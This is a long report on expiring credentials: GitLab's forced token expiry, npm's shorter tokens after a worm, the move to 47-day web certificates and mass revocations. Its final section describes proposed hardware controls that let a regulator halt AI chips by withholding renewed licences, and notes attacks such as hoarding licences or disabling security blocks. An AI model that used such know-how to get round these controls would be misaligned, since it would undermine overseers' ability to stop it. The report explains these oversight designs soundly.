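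Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates altogether at 18:37 UTC and had resumed from its older roots by 21:03, according to Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). The pause was well within the usual renewal margin of a 90-day certificate. Let's Encrypt then revoked the faulty cross-signatures and issued new ones. The websites' certificates remained valid, but it advised sites that needed the new cross-signature in their chain to renew.

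Later that month, a user found two suppliers' servers sending a cross-signed certificate that had expired in September 2025. Forum volunteers replied in *Possible expired ISRG Root X2 cert included in chain starting ~May28th?* (2026) that Let's Encrypt had not supplied it since 2024. They suspected that somebody had assembled the servers' chain by hand. The expired certificate had done no harm for months because clients had another path to a trusted root, until the change to the new roots removed that path. An expired certificate can cause an outage long after its end date, when somebody changes a different part of the chain.

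Longer chains are themselves a problem for small devices. In *Generation Y rollout* (2026), the operator of a large fleet of embedded devices wrote that the fourth certificate in the new default chain exceeded some devices' memory limits, and that many of those devices were hard to repair remotely. Other members suggested a chain with a more compact signature type, or a private certificate authority for the fleet.

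In July 2026, *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance*, published by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, described a routine renewal after which visitors could not verify a site belonging to one of its authors. The renewal program had left the new intermediate certificate out of the chain. The article also blamed Debian, a version of Linux, for not updating its list of roots since early 2025. A reader asked how a newer list could help if the server did not send the intermediate. The objection is sound, because the new roots had not yet reached any public list a few weeks earlier, and even a client with every root cannot connect a website's certificate to one of them without the intermediate.

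## GitLab's expiring access tokens and the concessions that followed

The access tokens that stopped working on GitLab.com on 14 May 2024 originally had no end date, unlike the root certificate that expired in 2021, which had one from the start. GitLab, a company whose software stores program code and runs automated jobs on it, had added end dates to the tokens a year earlier to limit the damage from stolen ones. It had announced the change, but many customers were not ready when the tokens expired on schedule.

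### Tokens without an owner

When a developer saves a change to a program's code, an automated series of jobs called a pipeline builds the program, tests it and often installs it on the company's servers. Nobody is there to type a password, so an engineer creates an access token once and stores it in the pipeline's settings, where it may stay for years.

People may change jobs before their tokens expire. Suppose an engineer creates a personal token in 2020 for a script that delivers software to a customer, and leaves the company in 2022. If the company blocks the engineer's account, the token becomes unusable and the script stops. If the account stays open, the script keeps working, but the expiry warning goes to a mailbox nobody reads.

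GitLab also offers tokens that belong to a project or a group of projects. It sends expiry warnings for these tokens to the project's maintainers or the group's owners. They may never have seen the token, in which case they have to work out what it is for and which scripts use it before they can replace it.

Forgotten tokens are a security risk too. GitLab (2023) warned that people often leave powerful tokens unchanged for years, during which copies can end up in logs and configuration files. *Add a rake task to revoke all access tokens*, a proposal in GitLab's issue tracker, points out that a long-neglected token will probably go unused until an attacker finds it.

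### The expiry of 14 May 2024

GitLab announced in September 2022 that it would abolish access tokens without an expiry date. On GitLab.com, its hosted service, it set all existing ones to expire on 14 May 2024, and from 15 May 2023 it limited new tokens to a lifetime of 365 days. Many organisations run GitLab on their own servers. The rule applied to them from version 16.0, which GitLab (2023) released on 22 May 2023, and their old tokens were due to expire one year after they upgraded. At FHNW, a Swiss university, the old tokens were due to expire on 25 June 2024.

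GitLab sent two emails about each token, one seven days before it expired and one the day before. Someone responsible for 50 tokens expiring on the same day would have received 100 emails within a week. GitLab had also explained the change on its blog in October 2023.

The tokens expired at midnight UTC, and GitLab.com began rejecting every request that used one. GitLab's public incident page, *2024-05-14* (2024), calls this a planned activity. In *Backport token expiration rake tasks*, a later request to GitLab's release managers, an employee wrote that "a large number of our customers were not prepared". Neither page gives a number. The figure of 1,565,353 tokens in GitLab's *Access token Rake tasks* is sample output in a manual, not a count of the tokens on GitLab.com.

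Programs made the outage worse by retrying. GitLab.com blocked requests for an hour after more than 30 failed attempts in three minutes, and a job retrying with an expired token could soon exceed that. The limit applies to an IP address, so the block could presumably also stop jobs on the same machine whose tokens were still valid. GitLab raised the limit to 500 attempts a minute, 50 times the old rate, and shortened the block to 15 minutes. The limit slows down people who guess passwords, so GitLab gave up a little security to get its customers working again. Microsoft had also loosened a safety limit during the Teams outage.

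Customers also had trouble finding the tokens to replace, because the website does not show expired ones, according to GitLab's documentation. A GitLab employee wrote a script that listed expired group and project tokens.

GitLab could have reduced the sudden disruption by spreading the expiry dates over a year, as Microsoft had considered doing with its certificates after the Azure outage of 2013. On average, one old token in 365 would have expired each day, but large customers would have had small failures throughout the year instead of a large one on a single day.

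### Extending and renewing tokens

Organisations with their own servers mostly had a later deadline, and GitLab published scripts in its documentation to help them meet or postpone it. One script finds all tokens due to expire in a given month. Another extends every token with a particular expiry date to six months from the day the script runs. A later tool shows the ten most common expiry dates on a server and lets an administrator extend or remove the date for all the tokens that share it. GitLab added this tool to versions as old as 16.0. It had hoped to include 15.9 so that administrators could find the affected tokens before they upgraded.

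By default, the tool extends tokens by one year, so tokens that were due to expire together still will, a year later. In *PSA*, Antoine Beaupré (2024), who helps run the Tor Project's servers, told colleagues that the next "catastrophe" would come in May 2025, when the tokens they had fixed in May 2024 expired. In January 2024, his team had noticed that the first expiry was coming, but it had to find the affected tokens more or less by itself, according to the Tor Project's *Handle GitLab access token mandatory expiration*.

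GitLab's longer-term remedy was automatic renewal. Since version 16.0, a program can send its current token to GitLab and receive a new one, which lasts a week by default. GitLab revokes the old token immediately, so the program has to save the new one everywhere the old one was stored. If it crashes first, it may have no valid token left.

Beaupré complained that easier renewal made the security measure "moot". A thief can also renew a stolen token indefinitely by exchanging each token for a new one. To prevent this, GitLab watches for a token that somebody tries to exchange twice. It cannot tell whether the thief or the owner came first, so it revokes the newest token in the series and both lose access. This doesn't protect a token that its owner has forgotten, because nobody makes the second attempt and the thief keeps access. It can also cut off access when there has been no theft, because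 two copies of the same renewal job running at once look like one.

### What GitLab conceded

GitLab made its first concession six months before the mass expiry. In version 16.6, released on 16 November 2023, GitLab (2023) let administrators and group owners exempt service accounts' tokens from expiry. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person and cannot sign in to the website. The exemption prevents jobs from failing when a token would have expired, but a stolen token works until somebody notices and revokes it. An administrator can limit the damage by giving the account few permissions. GitLab restricted the exemption to its paid editions (*Support optional token expiration mechanism for service accounts*), and Beaupré resented the restriction.

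The exemption did not cover renewals. GitLab's *Service account tokens set to never expire have a forced expiration date* reports that when an owner renewed a token with no end date, the new one expired after seven days by default and a year at most. A team that replaced a permanent token because it feared a leak might therefore see the new one fail the following week, which gave careful teams a reason to keep old tokens.

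The second concession concerned the 365-day maximum. In GitLab's *Adjust the max expiration date of access tokens to 13 months*, a customer called it "a terrible policy" because anyone who renews a little early has to renew earlier every year. The customer preferred the 13-month maximum that web certificates then had, which allows renewal on a fixed date such as the second Tuesday of June. A 365-day token created on that day in 2027 (8 June) would expire on 7 June 2028, six days before that year's second Tuesday of June. Boeckel's *Extend maximum token and SSH key expiration to 400 days* proposed a limit that would leave 29 days to spare in this example.

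Extending the one-year limit on tokens by up to 35 days is a low-risk way to prevent missed renewals, since a thief would gain at most those extra days. GitLab took up the idea. *Additional updates to PAT buffered expiration flow*, a later code change, ties the maximum lifetime to a switch in the software, though it is unclear when the switch became available and for whom.

GitLab made its largest concession on 24 July 2024, ten weeks after the outage. It stopped adding expiry dates to old tokens when customers upgraded their own servers from a version before 16.0. It also let these customers turn off mandatory expiry for new tokens, as some had demanded before version 16.0. GitLab's *Planning deprecation of non-expiring tokens with opt-out* had argued that each company should decide how secure its tokens are. The Tor Project and Wikimedia both turned mandatory expiry off. In February 2025,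 Wikimedia's engineers also agreed to extend or remove the expiry dates on active tokens.

On these servers, a stolen token can again work until someone revokes it. The concession is still defensible, because the organisation that accepts the risk is also the most likely to suffer from a theft. GitLab could hardly have enforced the rule there anyway. *How to extend expiration of access tokens*, a thread on its forum, contains a database command that extends tokens by five years.

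In another thread, *Could you please revert recent token changes which break existing tokens!?*, a user suggested that tokens should expire only after a year without use. This would have removed forgotten tokens without stopping any job that ran at least once a year, but a thief could have kept a stolen token valid by using it.

### Shorter tokens at npm

npm is the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. Anyone who steals a token that can publish there can add malicious code to a package that many other people install.

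On 14 September 2025, GitHub, the company that runs npm, learned of a worm called Shai-Hulud that did this automatically. When a developer installed an infected package, a script in it stole passwords and tokens. The worm then used the tokens to infect more packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 compromised packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure may refer to versions.

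GitHub first planned to limit npm publishing tokens to seven days. After hearing from package maintainers, it made seven days the default and 90 the maximum, as announced in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The default had been 30 days, with no maximum. In October, GitHub said existing tokens would keep their expiry dates, but on 5 November, in its *npm security update* (2025), it changed all expiry dates after 3 February 2026 to that day. Many tokens therefore shared an expiry date, as at GitLab, but with 90 days' notice instead of a year. On 9 December, three weeks later than planned, GitHub revoked npm's older "classic" tokens, which gave broad access to an account.

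Most maintainers quoted in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) supported stricter rules but objected to parts of the plan. Wesley Todd disliked having to create a token by hand every week because npm had no proper way to automate this. Eric Cornelissen warned that people who have to keep recreating tokens will give them more permissions than they need, because that takes less work. Jordan Harband doubted that shorter token lifetimes would have prevented any real attack, since thieves mostly use tokens they have just stolen.

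Limiting token lifetimes to days reduces the number of valid tokens a thief can find, though Harband is right that it does not stop a thief who acts within minutes. Suppose a maintainer creates a new token for one release a year and leaves it on a laptop. A worm that arrives on a random day finds a valid token about 2% of the time if tokens last seven days (7 ÷ 365), and about 25% if they last 90. A pipeline that renews its token regularly always holds a valid one, so the limit gives it no protection against a fast thief.

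*npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the change also broke pipelines. Adam Jones, commenting on the migration, explained that maintainers with personal GitHub accounts often have to replace a token separately in each code repository, and some have hundreds of packages. *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (GitHub, 2025) also announced two-hour sessions for people who log in to npm from their own computers. After many complaints, npm extended the sessions to 12 hours within days.

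GitHub would prefer that pipelines store no tokens. With "trusted publishing", the service that runs a pipeline verifies the identity of each job, and the job receives a credential that works only for that job. This removes the need to renew tokens, but at the time of Gooding's report it worked with only a few such services and could not publish the first version of a package.

In 2026, GitHub moved from limiting how long tokens last to limiting what they can do. Some npm tokens let automated jobs skip two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A thief could use such a token to create new ones and so keep access after it expired. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced on 31 July that these tokens could no longer create others or change who maintains a package. From about January 2027, they will also be unable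 to publish directly, and a maintainer will have to approve each release that a job submits with one. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes version 12 of npm's software, which no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them. This blocks the method the worm used to steal tokens.

### Why the two services moved in opposite directions

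GitLab moved towards longer token lifetimes because of an outage, whereas npm shortened its lifetimes because of theft. The evidence is good for npm, because GitHub gave the worm as its reason. It is also fairly good for GitLab's July 2024 opt-out, which came with tools for customers caught unprepared by the expiry. It is weaker for GitLab's other two concessions, since one came before the outage and the argument for the other was about awkward calendar dates.

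Even without a recent incident, GitHub had reason to prefer shorter token lifetimes than GitLab did. When an npm token expires, a maintainer cannot publish a new version, but people can still download the existing ones. An expired GitLab token can stop any job that depends on it. A stolen npm token can harm strangers who install the package, whereas a token stolen from a company's own GitLab server mainly harms that company.

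Complaints also led npm to allow longer lifetimes, from seven days to a maximum of 90 for tokens and from two hours to 12 for sessions, while it was tightening its rules overall. Outages do not always lead to looser expiry rules. Mozilla stopped checking the dates on add-ons' own certificates after an early failure, but SoftBank and Microsoft kept their expiry dates and promised to track them better. Two cases cannot show which response is more common, especially since a service that shortens its tokens without trouble attracts little attention.

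## The decision to cut web certificates to 47 days

While GitLab was loosening its limits, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for public web certificates, kept tightening its own. In April 2025 it voted to lower the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. An operator who used to renew once a year will then have to renew about once a month.

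### From five years to 398 days

The CA/Browser Forum's first rules let a certificate last 60 months and scheduled a later reduction to 39, according to the text of its 2025 ballot. By the time of that vote the limit was 398 days, which left a company that renewed every year 33 days to fix a failed renewal. Members had proposed similar reductions in Ballot 185 in 2017 and Ballot SC-022 in 2019.

The 2019 proposal for roughly annual renewal (CA/Browser Forum, 2019) was partly a response to misconduct by certificate authorities. Browser makers often apply a new rule only to certificates issued after a certain date. An authority can evade such a rule by backdating new certificates, and past and present members of the forum had done so several times. A short maximum lifetime makes backdating less useful. If certificates can last five years, one backdated by six months still has four and a half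 years left, but under a 398-day limit it has only about seven months. The proposal described annual renewal as "a starting point for further improvements", so readers had reason to expect further reductions.

### The vote of April 2025

Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the new ballot, SC-081v3, and colleagues from Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo endorsed it. He opened the debate on 28 January 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *Discussion Period Begins*), and the vote closed on 11 April. Of the 30 certificate authorities that took part, 25 voted yes and five abstained: Entrust, IdenTrust, Japan Registry Services, SECOM Trust Systems and TWCA. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes, and nobody voted no. The ballot took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*).

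The certificate authorities may have been less enthusiastic than their support suggests. A browser maker can impose a limit without a vote by making its browser reject certificates that exceed it, so an authority had little to gain from opposing all four browser makers.

The table gives the steps, with dates from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The other columns are simple arithmetic for one certificate.

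| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year, each on the last day | Renewals a year, each at two-thirds of the lifetime | Renewal margin at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 1.4 | 133 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 2.7 | 67 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 5.5 | 33 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 11.8 | 16 days |

The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029*, a certificate seller's guide, gives about one, then two, four and eight renewals a year as the maximum validity falls in steps to 47 days. These figures assume that the operator uses every certificate until its last day. An operator who wants time to fix a failed renewal needs about twelve a year under the 47-day limit.

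The ballot also cuts how long an authority may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). With monthly renewals, the authority will have to repeat the check every time. A firewall rule that blocks the check will therefore show up within weeks, whereas under the old rules an earlier successful check could hide the problem for a year.

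### Arguments for and against

The ballot's supporters cited mistakes by certificate authorities, in addition to the general reasons for expiry, stale certificates and unreliable revocation. If an authority checks a domain improperly, a shorter lifetime limits how long the resulting certificate can be used. Shorter lifetimes also help when researchers find a weakness in a cryptographic method, because the last certificates that use it expire sooner. The supporters considered better automation only a side benefit.

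The argument most relevant to outages is that anyone with a public certificate should already be able to replace it within a day, because authorities have always had to revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, such as the theft of a key. On this view, a 47-day limit is less demanding than the existing rule. The ballot's text concedes that many operators never prepared for such a revocation. They could manage without preparing because most certificates expire without being revoked. Under the new limit they will have to replace every certificate at least once every 47 days, which is a real increase in work even if they should have been prepared already.

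TWCA, the Taiwanese authority that abstained, objected only to the last step. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA called the reduction from 100 days to 47 "too drastic" and feared that sites unable to automate would go back to unencrypted HTTP. (AppViewX sells certificate management, so it benefits when people worry about the change.) Operators have a reason to switch to HTTP, because browsers show only a discreet notice for an HTTP site but a much more alarming warning for an expired certificate. Some Azure customers did switch when Microsoft's certificates expired in 2013, though only to get through the outage.

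Equipment that cannot renew its certificates automatically is the hardest case. Suppose a hospital has 200 devices that accept a new certificate only through an upload form. Its staff would fill in 200 forms a year with yearly renewal, but about 2,350 with 47-day certificates renewed every 31 days. The hospital could put a newer machine in front of the devices to handle the encrypted connections and renew automatically, but this adds another component that can fail. It could also run a private certificate authority, because the forum's limits apply only to publicly trusted certificates. It would then have to install its own root certificate on every computer that connects to the devices, which is feasible if the hospital owns those computers but not if patients connect from home.

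The supporters did not claim to know how many operators are in this position. The ballot spreads the steps over four years because, according to its text, nobody could identify all the effects in advance and the forum might need to change course. Scott Helme, who supports shorter lifetimes, thought the schedule was slow. In *shorter certificates are coming*, he described it as a return to the long-term trend "at a reduced pace".

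### How software renews a certificate

Monthly renewal is practical for most sites because of ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), a protocol that lets a server obtain certificates without human involvement. A client program on the server asks the certificate authority for a certificate, publishes the random value that proves control of the domain, and sends a public key. The authority signs a certificate for the key, and the client downloads the certificate with its chain. ACME does not cover the next stage, in which the client or the operator installs the certificate and makes the server load it. Azure's renewal failed at this stage in 2013.

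An ordinary client renews on its own schedule, for example at two-thirds of the certificate's lifetime. An extension called ACME Renewal Information (ARI) lets the authority set the timing instead. The authority publishes a suggested renewal period for each certificate. The client checks this period regularly and picks a random moment within it, which spreads the load on the authority. If the authority has to revoke a certificate, it changes the period to one that has already begun or passed. The client then renews at its next check, ideally before the revocation.

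Let's Encrypt (2026) included this step in the yearly mass-revocation rehearsal that Mozilla requires. In the scenario, Let's Encrypt had missed a rule change and reused domain checks for 30 days instead of 10. It revoked certificates only on its test system, but planned to tell clients to renew immediately, as in a real incident. ARI helps only if the client supports it and checks for updates often enough. With a 24-hour deadline, a client that checks once a day might not receive the notice until the time has run out.

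Very short lifetimes make revocation almost unnecessary. The forum exempts short-lived certificates from the usual duty to revoke. It first defined them as lasting at most 10 days, with the limit later falling to 7. Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates qualify under both limits. Its default lifetime of 90 days will still be allowed under the 100-day limit of 2027, but Let's Encrypt will have to roughly halve it by March 2029.

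### How much more reliable renewals have to be

Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and each renewal has a 0.5% chance of failing. Both figures are invented for illustration.

- If the company replaces each certificate every 398 days, it performs 1,000 × 365 ÷ 398 ≈ 917 renewals a year, of which about 4.6 fail.
- If it has 47-day certificates and renews them every 31 days, it performs 1,000 × 365 ÷ 31 ≈ 11,774 renewals, of which about 59 fail.

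To get back to 4.6 failures a year, the company has to reduce the failure rate by a factor of 398 ÷ 31 ≈ 13, to about 0.04%, or one failure in 2,600 renewals. People who copy files by hand are unlikely to be that reliable. At half an hour per renewal, their work would also grow from about 460 hours a year to almost 5,900, which is more than three full-time jobs.

A failed renewal causes an outage only if nobody repairs it before the certificate expires. Suppose the company used to renew every 365 days, 33 days before expiry, and repaired nine out of ten failures in time. With 5 failures a year, it had an average of one outage every two years. With 59 failures a year and 16 days to repair each one, it would have to repair more than 99% of them in time to keep the same outage rate.

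The calculation may also exaggerate the number of failures, because it assumes that each renewal is a new chance for something to go wrong. Many faults arise from other changes, such as a new firewall rule or an employee's departure. If five such changes a year break the renewal of a certificate, there are five broken renewals a year whatever the certificate's lifetime. Frequent renewal then reveals the fault sooner, after about 16 days on average instead of 199, while somebody may still remember the change. Real failures include both kinds, so the number should rise by less than a factor of 13, though nobody seems to have measured the increase.

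Large companies can notice failed renewals more easily than small ones. A company that renews 1,000 certificates on a 31-day cycle has about 32 due every day. If a bug stops all renewals, roughly 500 will have failed before the first certificate expires, and even a careless operator should notice that. The owner of a single website has only one failed renewal to notice and may never read the log.

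### The first months under the 200-day limit

In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day SSL/TLS certificates*, Sectigo's chief compliance officer predicted "major internet instability" for 1 October 2026. The first certificates issued under the new 200-day limit would expire that day. Sectigo sells certificates and tools to manage them, so it stood to gain from the warning. There was also little reason to expect everything to fail at once, because only certificates issued on 15 March for the full 200 days, and not renewed early, would expire on 1 October. Those issued later would expire gradually after that.

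Some operators have not yet been affected by the change. A company that obtained a 398-day certificate on 14 March 2026, the last day of the old limit, can use it until mid-April 2027. By then the limit will be 100 days, so the company will go from renewing once a year to renewing at least four times a year.

Figures on how many outages expired certificates cause come mostly from companies that sell products to prevent them. SSL Dragon, a certificate seller, says in a press release that 45% of organisations had weekly certificate outages in 2025, up from 12% in 2022. It gives no source or method, so the figure doesn't help in judging the new limit. SSL Dragon also expects that with shorter lifetimes, broken automation will replace forgotten renewals as the cause of outages. This claim is more credible because it agrees with what happened at Azure and with the expired intermediate certificates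 of 2021.

More frequent renewal also makes sites more dependent on certificate authorities, several of which had trouble in 2026. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May because its cross-signatures were faulty. GoDaddy, an American company that registers domains and issues certificates, began investigating a problem with new certificates on 14 October, according to Pingoru's *SSL Certificates Degraded* (2026). On 11 November Cloudflare could not deploy some customer-supplied certificates and asked customers to pause replacements. Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026) notes that certificates already in use kept working.

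Interruptions of a few hours fall well within the renewal margin, but they are more serious when the authority must also revoke certificates because of its own mistake, since it may stop issuing just when customers need replacements. Such mistakes were common in 2026. On 3 April, SSL.com revoked certificates en masse because of a fault in the software that automates renewals. Its *Compliance Update* (2026) explains that a supplier's component had checked domains from several points on the internet in a way that did not quite follow the rules, although the checks had succeeded.

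HARICA, a Greek certificate authority that serves many universities, made some customers replace their certificates twice. In *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), CESNET, the Czech academic network, told administrators that all server certificates issued through the academic service between 27 March and 20 July would become invalid on 25 July. Some had already replaced theirs because of an earlier HARICA mistake. The incident report, *HARICA* (2026), concerns certificates that listed a use HARICA's own published policy no longer permitted. It is in Mozilla's Bugzilla, the public tracker where authorities report such breaches.

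### Two mass revocations and the pressure to delay

A revocation deadline tests whether a certificate authority will stop its own customers' websites on time. The American authority DigiCert faced one in July 2024. It had let customers prove control of a domain by adding a random value to the domain's address records, but for some customers it had left out the underscore that the rules require at the start of the value. The underscore prevents confusion with an ordinary host name. Although the risk of such confusion was tiny, DigiCert had to revoke the certificates within 24 hours (DigiCert, 2024). SecurityWeek put the number of certificates at 83,000.

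DigiCert reported the next day that some customers who ran critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting essential services. It approached the browser makers with these customers. Rowley explains in *DigiCert*, the company's report on the delay, that the company had been working towards the 24-hour deadline until these discussions. DigiCert finished revoking the certificates on 3 August at about 19:30 UTC, according to its status page, five days after it announced the problem.

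GoDaddy's case in October 2026 involved almost five times as many certificates and even less danger. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, the company reported that someone outside it had noticed that its certificates contained different policy identifiers and links from those listed in the document describing them. GoDaddy stopped issuing, corrected the document and resumed. But the existing certificates were still noncompliant because they had broken the published policy when they were issued, so GoDaddy had to revoke 404,607 of them within five days.

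| Time (UTC) | Certificates revoked |
|---|---|
| 18 October, 23:45 (deadline) | 170,566 (42%) |
| 19 October, 05:29 | 227,422 (56%) |
| 21 October | All that were still valid |

In its report on the delay, also filed as *GoDaddy* in Mozilla Bugzilla, the company said it contacted customers, including governments, banks and health services, by email, text message and telephone. It had warned before the deadline that it would not finish in time. The final list was slightly shorter, at 403,643 certificates, according to Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026). GoDaddy revoked 378,067 of these, and the other 25,576 had expired.

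Some customers had not installed replacements before the revocation. GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported on 22 October that some of Gibraltar's government sites might show warnings or be unreachable. The government advised visitors not to click past the warnings. The same day, the software company Etail Solutions was still preparing a replacement for a certificate that covered all its subdomains, according to its notice in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). Other customers had a new certificate in their GoDaddy account, but their site still presented the old one. Baran's *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures* (2026) reports that GoDaddy warned about this risk.

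Both authorities had a reasonable case for delay, because revoking the certificates immediately would have hurt the public more than the faults in them did. But authorities have also missed deadlines when the danger was real. In November 2021, GoDaddy failed to revoke about 310,000 certificates within five days of discovering that their private keys were exposed, according to the company's own report (brittany, 2021, *GoDaddy*). The Chinese authority SHECA postponed a required revocation from 13 to 21 October 2025, according to *SHECA* on Mozilla Bugzilla.

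Automation reduces the pressure but does not remove it. Microsoft's certificate authority missed a five-day deadline in 2025 over a typing error in a document. Reviewers in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* were surprised because they had understood that only about 10% of its domains depended on manual work. A tenth of the customers may be enough to delay the authority if they cannot replace their certificates quickly.

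GoDaddy would still have had to revoke the certificates if their lifetimes had been shorter, because a mistake in every certificate affects every site, whatever the lifetime. But customers would have had more practice replacing certificates, since each would have done it within the previous few weeks. And any certificate that GoDaddy was slow to revoke would have expired within 47 days, even if the customer had asked for a delay, because nobody can change the end date of a certificate that is already in use.

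Browser makers can act much faster than this when the danger is obvious. On 17 October 2026, while GoDaddy was still telephoning customers, a researcher found that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates of the Indian authority eMudhra were numbers smaller than 256. Anyone could find such a key by trying every value, and then sign a certificate for any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates the same day, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. The browser makers did not need eMudhra's cooperation. Blocking the intermediates should have interrupted few sites, because eMudhra said it had issued no customer certificates from them.

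Even so, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported in November that some command-line programs on Macs kept trusting the intermediates until Apple updated the operating system. The intermediates had been public for about 18 months. The 47-day limit would not have protected users, because it applies to websites' certificates and not to intermediates. An attacker with an intermediate's key can sign a new 47-day certificate whenever the last one expires.

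Certificate authorities also stop websites on purpose. Foreign authorities revoked 10,974 certificates of about 1,300 Russian organisations between July and early November 2026, mostly because of sanctions, according to the Russian news site CNews (2026). The figures come from the domain registrar RuCenter and the Russian authority TCI, which promote Russian certificates as an alternative. RuCenter complained that anyone can ask an authority to revoke a certificate on these grounds and that the authority's checks sometimes go wrong. With a 47-day limit, an authority could stop such a site within weeks by declining to renew its certificate, unless the owner found another authority willing to issue one.

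## Proposals to let AI run only on renewed permission

Certificates were meant to prove identity, but they also let a certificate authority stop a website by refusing to renew its certificate. Some researchers want to build the same power into AI hardware on purpose, so that a system may run only while an overseer keeps renewing its permission. For AI chips, this exists only as a set of designs. AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps, already work under a weaker version because the tokens they use to reach other services expire.

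In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro list several forms of the idea as problems for researchers to solve. One, which they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is a processor that needs a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens, to keep working. If the tokens expired soon after issue, the issuer could shut down every system that depended on them by halting the supply. A regulator could also give tokens in bulk to an approved project, which would pass them on to its own machines. Another form is software with a built-in expiry date, which the chip would enforce with its own clock.

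### Offline licensing

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more concrete proposal to put a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. A chip with a valid licence could therefore still stop because its owner had missed a firmware update. The same month, the research institute RAND published a working paper on similar mechanisms. Its abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

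CNAS pointed out that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts and that some companies used hardware licences commercially. It estimated that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. It is called offline licensing because the chip needs signed licences but no permanent connection to the regulator. It works as follows:

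1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number and asks for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file with the chip's number, a licence number and an amount of use, and signs the file with its private key.
3. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence in its memory. It checks the signature, the chip's number and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
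4. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
6. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about 7.7 days (10¹⁵ ÷ 1.5 billion ÷ 86,400).

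Each chip has its own meter, so chips that started on different days would stop on different days, whereas every copy of a certificate expires in the same second. But if a company started thousands of chips together to train one model, they would run out at about the same time.

### How long a licence would last

Nobody has settled how long these licences should last. Petrie wanted regulators to issue enough licences at a time to spare owners work, but few enough that regulators could still halt the chips in an emergency. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves the size of the allowance open, noting that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which have both benefits and drawbacks.

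In Petrie's firmware design, a chip would ideally store several licences so that it did not stop between one and the next. A chip with four one-week licences could run for almost four weeks without contacting the regulator, but a regulator who wanted to stop it might have to wait just as long. Petrie therefore treats hoarding licences as a form of attack. Before issuing more, the regulator could defend against this by requiring signed evidence from the chip that it had used its old ones.

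A chip would lose the rest of its current licence when switched off, because saving the meter reading would require memory the owner could not tamper with. If the power failed on the first day of a one-week licence, the chip would need a new licence six days early.

Existing hardware also limits how short the licences can be. The most secure place to record used licences is a row of microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, licences would have to last at least 18 days on average (1,826 ÷ 100) for the chip to work for five years. Every power cut would use up another fuse. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh permission each time it starts, but it would then depend on the regulator at that moment.

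The firmware design has no grace period once the last licence runs out. Its only protection against a late renewal is the spare licences.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

To avoid relying on a single firmware check that an attacker could defeat, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block would control an essential task, such as routing data, and perform it only with recent permission. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

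The blocks stop when they receive no message because, as Petrie explains, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Certificate revocation messages also cannot be delivered reliably.

In the main version of this design, a block cannot store spare licences because it generates a random number and accepts only a licence that the issuer has signed for that number. Its allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip is switched on. A data centre that lost electricity for a minute would therefore have to contact the issuer before resuming work, even if its chips had days of permission left when the power failed. Under the firmware design, chips with spare licences could restart immediately.

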